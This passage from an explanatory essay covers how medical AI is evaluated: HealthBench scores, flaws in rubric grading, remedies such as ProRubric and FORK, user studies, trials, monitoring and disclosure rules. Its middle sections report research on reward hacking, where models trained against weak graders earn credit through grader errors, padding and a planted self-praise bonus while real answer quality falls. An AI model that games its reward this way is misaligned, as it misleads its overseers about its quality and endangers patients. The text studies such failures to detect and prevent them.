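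HealthBench Professional followed in 2026. Its 525 conversations come from physicians testing a chat assistant for clinicians. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists its three areas as consultations, documentation and medical research. In about a third of the conversations, physicians deliberately looked for weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A model that scores 60 may therefore do better on a clinician's ordinary questions.

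Both tests average the scores of all their conversations, and HealthBench Professional also adjusts for length, because longer answers tend to meet more criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical AI, reports these length-adjusted scores out of 100. The last column covers the ten models that ranked highest overall in that comparison.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of ten models |
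|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 |
| Psychiatry | 70.2 | 64.6 | 53.5 | 49.4 |

All ten models scored higher on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions. This may be partly because the communication criteria were easier, but a model's explanations could also lead patients to trust its decisions more than they should. Scores for safety and ethics varied the most, from 21.0 to 62.5. *InclusionMed* left the original HealthBench out of its index because that benchmark no longer distinguished well between the tested models.

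*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) scored models on HealthBench's mental-health conversations and found that the newest release in each leading family did worse than its predecessor. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, down from 0.620 for Claude Opus 5. The drop is small but probably not due to chance (95% confidence interval, 0.013 to 0.045).

Scores are comparable only if the same model graded the answers. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B to grade a model that OpenAI had graded with GPT-4.1. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on HealthBench and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard. The difference came from the grader rather than the answers, so a company could raise its scores more by choosing a lenient grader than by training its model for months.

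### Scoring two answers by hand

Suppose a mother writes that her six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks how much paracetamol to give. A fever at this age needs urgent assessment. One three-sentence answer tells her to go to the emergency department now, explains that the baby could have a serious infection, and says not to give paracetamol unless a doctor advises it. A second answer gives 20 sentences of advice on home care and suggests seeing whether the fever settles by morning. The rubric below is invented.

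| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to take the baby to emergency care now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean serious infection | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Says not to give paracetamol unless a doctor advises it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tells her to keep offering feeds | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lists signs of dehydration | 4 | 0 | 4 |
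| Suggests light clothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Acknowledges her worry | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the fever settles | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **24** |

The positive criteria are worth 40 points, so the short answer scores 20 / 40 = 0.50 and the long one 24 / 40 = 0.60. Each criterion is reasonable and the grader made no mistake, but the answer that keeps a sick baby at home gets the higher score. The criterion for going to emergency care would need more than 14 points to reverse the order, and HealthBench allows at most 10 per criterion. Even with a larger weight, adding a few more criteria about home care would put the long answer ahead again.

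A third answer could give all the home-care advice first and mention the emergency department only in its last line. It would still score a perfect 1.0, but a frightened parent might not read that far.

### Training against a weak grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model trains on such scores. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B.

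Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a reference panel that was not used in training. When grading the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong grader agreed on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. If an answer newly earns 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 13 of them, the rate of wrong credit is 65%. The true rate is probably higher, because a criterion is left out of the count if even one panel member accepts it.

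| Share of new credit that the panel rejected | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. Selecting answers for high scores also selects for the grader's errors, as with any noisy measure. Larger versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. They also began near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

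The same difference appeared on HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in this training. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader improved until the end of training and reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrong credits and found three kinds of error, which the baby's fever can illustrate:

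- **Accepting part of a requirement (36%).** A criterion asks the answer to send the baby to hospital and explain why. The grader gives full credit for the explanation alone.
- **Treating something implied as stated (35%).** A criterion asks for a warning about paracetamol. The answer says to ask a pharmacist about medicines, and the grader assumes that this covers it.
- **Matching too loosely (29%).** A criterion asks for emergency care now. The grader accepts advice to see a doctor if the baby gets worse.

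The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the different kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Better graders therefore seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Developers could prevent some errors of the first kind by splitting any criterion that contains "and", though this would give a model more items to earn points on.

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to prove that any one of them made a model worse. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) got round this by planting a known bias, a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen habit, such as praising itself. Training a small model on HealthBench raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. Models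 learned to earn a bonus sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to appear in good answers, which may make the most natural-looking biases the hardest to catch early.

### Knowing when to stop

Under a weak grader, the training reward rises until the end of training, so it doesn't help decide when to stop. A panel of leading models is a better guide but expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the model being trained.

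1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each word (strictly, each *token*, a word or part of one) with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate how probable the model finds the same answers.
4. Subtract the average log-probability with the rubric from the average without it.

Suppose the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, a gap of −0.3. If the gap later shrinks to −0.1, the model now writes much the same way without the rubric as with it. Once the gap stops shrinking, the model is no longer learning the rubric's criteria, even if the reward is still rising.

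In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap is useful for detecting a bad grader but can't reveal a bad rubric, since a model that follows the rubric more closely will narrow the gap whether or not the rubric describes good answers.

### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem that the strong grader did not solve. They had the panel of three models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

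On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. The stronger grader still helped, since the overall decline was about twice as large with the weak one.

The rubrics' contents may explain why. About 90% of their weight was for including something in the answer, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76% and 23%. Doctors can't list every way an answer about a baby's fever might mislead, even if they can list what it should include. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and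 colleagues present this link as a correlation, because they did not retrain the model with a differently balanced rubric.

The study relies on AI judges to assess overall quality, and a judge without a rubric may prefer answers just because they are short. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that such judges can be unreliable. In a similar experiment on science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and another in 90%. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

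Better evidence comes from criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly and prominently. After rubric training, a small model's score on these criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. An AI model graded the answers.

### General rubrics

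The three main proposals change different parts of the reward. Health-SCORE, which appeared before the Scale AI study, uses 29 general criteria that Yang and colleagues condensed from HealthBench. They used software to group similar criteria, and experts then corrected the groups. For instance, one criterion about preserving a patient's details accurately and another about not inventing laboratory results became part of a general rule about staying faithful to the evidence.

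Before scoring an answer, a language model selects the general criteria relevant to the question. Qwen3-8B scored 0.35 on HealthBench's health-data tasks with this selection step and 0.05 when every criterion applied. Models trained this way did better than those trained on rubrics written by GPT-4.1, and were competitive with those trained on physicians' own criteria for each conversation. Developers can also put the selected criteria in a finished model's prompt, which requires no further training.

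Health-SCORE mainly makes rubrics cheaper to produce. Answers did not get longer, which is encouraging, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still learn stock phrases and unnecessary disclaimers. Health-SCORE also weights its criteria equally, regardless of urgency. The 29 criteria came only from the health-data tasks, such as summarising laboratory results, so they may omit some of what matters in an emergency or a conversation about grief.

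### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, attributes the problem to the way rubrics add up points. A model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy advice. The researchers tested this before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Other developers could run the same test on their own rubrics without training a model.

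The proposed solution, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of care. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. For the baby's fever, the first group could contain the criteria for advising emergency care, explaining why, giving the paracetamol warning and not suggesting a wait, worth 26 points in total. The other five criteria would form a home-care group worth 20 points.

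- Short answer: 26 / 46 = 0.57
- Long answer: 20 / 46 = 0.43

The short answer now scores higher. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's points. If the home-care group's clause applied whenever an answer delayed urgent care, the long answer would score zero.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, and appropriateness is the score on the criteria physicians agreed on, which no version of the model was trained on.

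| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Making answers shorter barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Changing the weights did not help. Grouping the criteria did help, even with their wording unchanged, which supports the paper's explanation. But a single overall score for the whole list worked as well as ProRubric in medicine and is simpler. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where the criteria require detailed reasoning.

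Every version trained with rewards remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness, because ProRubric adds up points across groups. An answer that recommends hospital for the baby and then gives all the home-care advice scores 1.0, so writing more still raises a model's score. After training with ProRubric, answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before.

The researchers also tried a penalty for departing from the original model, similar to the one that kept insulin software close to a trusted policy. The penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

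Training on example answers, without any reward, did better in medicine, raising appropriateness to 66.3 with coverage about equal to ProRubric's. It also had drawbacks, including a fall from 65.2% to 59.5% on a test of medical exam questions. These may be acceptable to a developer who has good example answers and wants only a consultation tool.

### Rewarding precision

Ryu, Kim and colleagues point out in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) that a rubric measures *recall*, the share of desired content that an answer includes. Their reward, FORK, also measures *precision*, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

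To judge necessity, FORK gives each criterion one credit and divides it among the sentences that address it. If four sentences all tell the mother to keep offering feeds, each receives a quarter. The grader then sets a minimum credit for a sentence to count as necessary, and separately checks whether each sentence is true. The reward combines precision P and recall R:

reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

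With β = 1, P and R count equally. The short answer about the fever covers criteria worth 20 of the 40 positive points, so R = 0.5. If all three of its sentences are necessary and correct, P = 1 and the reward is 0.67. The long answer has R = 0.75, but if only 6 of its 20 sentences pass, P = 0.3 and the reward is 0.43.

Ryu and colleagues used medical prompts to train the same small model that the Scale AI study used. The trained model's win rate is how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred it to the original.

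| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Overall preference of a grader | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the standard rubric's gain in recall with answers less than half as long. On HealthBench, its win rate was 74.1%, compared with 7.1% for the standard reward. Adding two criteria to the rubric, one for necessity and one for correctness, produced a win rate of 4.3% on the medical prompts. A model can easily make up for failing two items on a long list by meeting the others, whereas low precision reduces FORK's whole reward.

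A simpler method, in which a grader picks the better answer overall, had nearly as high a win rate as FORK, but FORK scored 5.0 points higher in recall and 5.7 points higher in precision. FORK's judgements of whether a sentence is necessary are not very reliable, as the training grader's judgements had a correlation of only 0.53 with those of three leading models. They also depend on the rubric, so a sentence that a particular patient needs may count as padding if no criterion covers it.

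FORK also does not solve the problem that ProRubric addresses. An answer with seven short, true sentences that meet every positive criterion except the one about emergency care would have a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 1. Its reward would be 0.86, well above the 0.67 for the answer that sends the baby to hospital. Developers could try calculating FORK's recall from ProRubric's groups, so that an answer that missed the referral would lose all credit for the first group, while padding would still lower precision.

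### The case for keeping rubrics

A rubric's points, like other explicit weights, can be challenged in a way that ratings and reward models cannot. A paediatrician could object that light clothing earns 4 points and emergency care only 10. Graders can also be good enough, at least on answers from models that have not learned to exploit them. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, in five of HealthBench's seven themes, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about whether an answer met a criterion at least as well as the average physician did.

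Rubric training can also produce large gains without reducing a model's medical knowledge. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the Korean company NAVER built for hospitals that can't send patient data outside. Earlier rubric training elsewhere had raised one model's HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its score on difficult exam questions from 22.4 to 17.6. NAVER trained separate specialist models for questions with known answers and for open conversations, then trained a single model to imitate each specialist on the tasks that specialist was trained for. For part of the training, NAVER also rewrote the rubrics in response to the model's latest answers to keep the criteria from becoming outdated.

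Training raised the model's score on HealthBench Hard from 23.8 to 51.5, while its scores on four multiple-choice tests fell by no more than 0.16 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 42.3 on HealthBench Hard under the same grader, but it was 11 points ahead of the trained model on published clinical cases that ask for a diagnosis or the next step. The HealthBench scores are not adjusted for response length, and they don't give a hospital enough evidence to conclude that the smaller model is better at clinical work.

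Physicians' criteria may be most useful when developers keep some of them out of training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used such held-out criteria to show that answers had become less appropriate while the ordinary score was rising. Adding those criteria to the reward might have taught the model to state emergency referrals more clearly, but the researchers would then have needed new criteria to find out what else had gone wrong.

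## Testing a metric before and after deployment

Physicians' held-out criteria revealed a failure that the training score missed, but no score for written answers can show whether patients do better. A hospital therefore needs several checks, and published guidance offers only limited help. López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, reviewed 46 frameworks and found that only 11.4% required rigorous validation suited to the tool's intended use and about a quarter addressed human oversight.

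### Checks before anyone relies on the system

A hospital should start by writing down the intended value, the proxy and who chose them. For a care-management programme, the value might be "extra nursing for the patients in the worst health, including those who rarely see a doctor". Anyone who compared that with a model trained on costs could see, before the model made a prediction, that very ill patients who rarely see a doctor may have low costs. Khan and colleagues recommend involving patients at this stage, since some care more about being able to do everyday tasks than about the risks that worry their doctors. The written statement can expose a badly chosen target, but it can't establish construct validity, which requires comparing the model's scores with other evidence.

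That comparison needs a second measure that developers have kept out of training. It should come from a different source, because two measures taken from the same records share the same gaps. If a model learned from diagnoses, a nurse visiting patients at home could find illness that no doctor had recorded, while a count of prescriptions would probably miss it. The self-internalization gap can't serve as the second measure because it relies on the same rubric as the reward. A second measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because rejecting versions that score badly on it selects for versions that score well. Developers should therefore save some cases for a single test of the final version.

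The hospital should repeat both comparisons for each group of patients. This can reveal a model that works well on average but badly for some people, though estimates for small groups are very uncertain. Suppose a test set of 1,000 patients includes 50 from a minority group, 5 of whom have the disease. If the model finds 4 of the 5, its true detection rate for that group could be from 28% to over 99% (95% confidence interval). If it found 80 out of 100 cases, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%. Even a large sample won't expose label bias unless the hospital also uses the second measure.

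In a *silent run*, the software scores current patients but staff don't see the results. This avoids a problem with testing on old records, which can make software look better than it is because they include test results that arrived too late to help. A silent run also shows how many alerts staff would receive. Suppose a hospital scores 300 inpatients every hour, or 7,200 scores a day. If 1% of those scores triggered false alarms, staff would receive about 72 a day. The run can't show how nurses would respond to those alarms or whether any patient would benefit.

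### Chatbots alone and with the public

How people use software can matter more than its medical knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten invented scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, then decided what care to seek, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

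The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
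| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Participants with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, roughly the difference between 47% and 33%.

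Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

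Common tests did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios from real people.

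The study took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are now well out of date. Current models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, and the study's percentages don't measure how today's chatbots perform. The mismatch with benchmarks is harder to dismiss, because developers still couldn't learn from a higher exam score what a worried person will leave out. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before public release.

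### Outcomes that patients care about

Nobody in that study was ill, so it measured decisions rather than health. To find out whether software helps patients, researchers have to run a trial that randomly assigns some patients or wards to it and tracks their outcomes. The choice of outcome matters as much as the randomisation. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised study of AI assistance in which 101 physicians wrote plans for medical cases. The main outcome was a score from the same rubrics and automated grader that the study used for language models. This can show whether AI helps doctors write plans that fit the rubrics, but those improvements might make no noticeable difference to patients.

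*Patient-important outcomes* are results that patients notice and care about, such as a stroke, an amputation, pain or losing the ability to do everyday tasks. Khan and colleagues cite a finding that only 18% of randomised trials related to diabetes used one as the primary outcome. They report that trials of medical AI seldom use such outcomes either, and attribute this to the convenience of surrogates such as cholesterol, which are easy to measure and produce plenty of training data.

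A trial that measures a proxy can need far fewer patients than one that measures the outcome itself. Suppose a hospital wants to test a sepsis alert, and 20% of sepsis patients currently die. It would need about 6,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18% at the usual 5% significance level. If it measured the time to the first antibiotic instead, and that time had a standard deviation of two hours, it could detect a 30-minute improvement with about 250 patients per group. The smaller trial is worth running because an alert that doesn't speed up treatment is unlikely to save lives. But clinicians could also give antibiotics faster by treating more people who have no infection, so a good result would justify a larger trial rather than a national launch.

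Khan and colleagues would not require a trial for INTERNIST-1, an early diagnostic program, because it in effect replaced a doctor's search of the medical literature. They consider trials essential for software that decides which scans a specialist should review, since a mistake could stop a patient from getting care. The exemption seems reasonable for tools used by trained doctors, but I would not extend it to tools used by the public, because Bean and colleagues' participants used chatbots in place of a web search and did worse.

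### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

A trial tests one version of the software for a limited time. Monitoring can detect later changes, such as a software update, a different mix of patients or nurses learning to ignore the alerts, but it provides weaker evidence about causes. Outcomes may change for reasons unrelated to the score, as with liver offers, and a predictive model may become less accurate because doctors are preventing the illness it predicts.

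The hospital should write its stopping rule before launch, when nobody has a success to defend. The rule needs a measurement, a limit and a named person who can switch the software off. If the hospital checks once a month and stops when the result is two standard errors worse than expected, it has a 42% chance over two years of switching off software that is working normally. A limit of three standard errors reduces that chance to 3%, but real harm would continue for longer. The hospital could investigate at two standard errors and switch the software off at three.

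Staff should also record how often they overrule the software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives an example from WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approvals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A hospital with such a figure would have good reason to look at the cases, although the AI may not have been wrong in every one.

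### A label for a model's values

None of these checks shows a doctor which values a model favours when values conflict. A group led by Isaac Kohane, who also leads the Human Values Project, has proposed a label to show this, called *Values In the Model*, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. As *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes it, developers would use the label to disclose any viewpoint they had built in, such as favouring a hospital that earns money from each procedure. The label would also show how the model's choices on a library of difficult cases compare with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others.

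In one case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses supplements. Asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% of clinicians prioritised her autonomy and 53% prioritised preventing harm. Answers also differed among fourteen language models. A label could show doctors which value a particular model usually prioritises before they read its advice.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* made a first attempt to collect data for such labels. With no patient preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in a heart case and 3 in a cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2 in both. A single overall rating for GPT-5.2 would hide the difference between specialties. When the researcher added a patient's preferences, every model reported taking them into account every time, but the ratings moved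 on average by only 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. The study used two cases and relied on the models' ratings of themselves, so it shows that the test is feasible, but its results can't be used to fill in a label.

It is unclear who would run the tests. The same study reports that the label's proposers found no existing organisation with the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. The testers will have to keep replacing the cases, because any that become public will eventually end up in developers' training data. A model trained on the label's cases could give balanced answers to them but lean towards intervention in other cases. A label that gave credit for mentioning the patient's values would be even easier to satisfy, since all four models already mention them. Buyers could also misuse an accurate label. For example, an insurer could use it to find the model that recommends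 the least care.

### Alignment plausibility

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, want developers to justify how they built a product as well as how it behaves. They start from mental-health chatbots, where a company may profit from keeping users talking. The developer would have to show three things:

1. It has specified the product's values in enough detail to guide clinical behaviour. "Support the user's wellbeing" is too general. "Don't give reassurance that feeds avoidance" is closer to what a therapist would need.
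2. Its training has instilled those values, with measurements at each stage.
3. Its oversight can detect slow harms, such as growing dependence over several months, and lead to corrections.

The argument would apply to a whole product, for a stated use and population, and a regulator would judge it. Williams and colleagues compare it to *biological plausibility*, the explanation that developers of medical products give for why a treatment or test should work. Under their proposal, developers would choose their own metrics, although regulators could set minimum expectations.

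That freedom is the proposal's weak point, because a developer could try 20 measures of dependence and build its case on the 5 that look best. Regulators could prevent this by making developers register their measures before testing, as researchers do for clinical trials. Williams and colleagues also identify a problem within training. Developers often use one language model to judge whether another follows the stated values, and a judge that has learned to favour pleasing answers may rate them highly in the other model.

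The comparison with biology also gives reason for caution, because the heart drugs tested in CAST had excellent biological plausibility but increased deaths. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence, before and after release, that a product follows its stated values. But a chatbot could follow its stated values without making its users any less depressed. It would be sensible to require this evidence before starting a trial, but it shouldn't replace the trial.

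### What developers must disclose

Since January 2025, US rules have required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it, including who paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data and how well it performs. MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency* reports that certified software supports more than 96% of US hospitals. A hospital could often have used these facts to work out that a tool meant to find need predicted cost instead. A new federal rule removes the requirement from 28 December 2026, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks.

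Nonalgorithmic sets out the government's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for anti-discrimination rules. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the information was for the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software, which I find convincing, because a doctor treating patients isn't deciding which product to buy. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review. Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

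The FDA is considering rules for medical devices that use generative AI and published a discussion paper in August (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's approach as judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA's paper is a consultation, so it creates no duty to disclose anything.

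The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring developers to disclose the objective function. For high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside certification, the developer's technical file must state what the system is designed to optimise for. Regulators and certifiers can inspect that file, while hospitals receive instructions covering the intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. Developers don't yet have to comply. As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

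Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration holds that a general-purpose AI system may count as a medical device if people use it for a medical purpose. According to Williams and colleagues, developers must either prevent such use or show that it is safe. Evidence of safety may matter more to patients than a disclosure, but a developer could provide it without explaining whose values the system follows.

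### A checklist for a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns nurses when a patient on an ordinary ward is developing sepsis. The hospital's committee sets a standard for each check in advance and records the results as they arrive.

| Check | Standard set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | Value: fewer deaths and less lasting disability from sepsis, without unwanted or needless treatment. Target: infection with new organ failure within 12 hours | Two former sepsis patients and the ward nurses approved it |
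| Second measure | Doctors who can't see the scores review 600 charts and agree with the target in at least 85% | 89%: passed |
| Patient groups | The alert finds at least 70% of cases in every group, with 100 or more cases per group | Lowest group 73%: passed |
| Silent run, eight weeks | At least half of all cases get an alert before a doctor orders antibiotics | 36 of 120 cases (30%): **failed** |
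| Trial, randomised by ward | More sepsis patients alive and living at home after 90 days, with no rise in needless antibiotics | Not started |
| Monitoring | Investigate at two standard errors below the expected share of early alerts, and stop at three. The chief nurse can switch the alert off | Not started |

During the silent run, the alert finds 90 of the 120 cases, but 54 of those alerts come after a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. The developer discovers that the model relies heavily on orders for blood tests, which doctors request when they suspect sepsis, so it has mostly learned to detect the doctors' suspicion. The hospital asks for a version that ignores those orders and repeats the checks from the second measure onwards with new charts.
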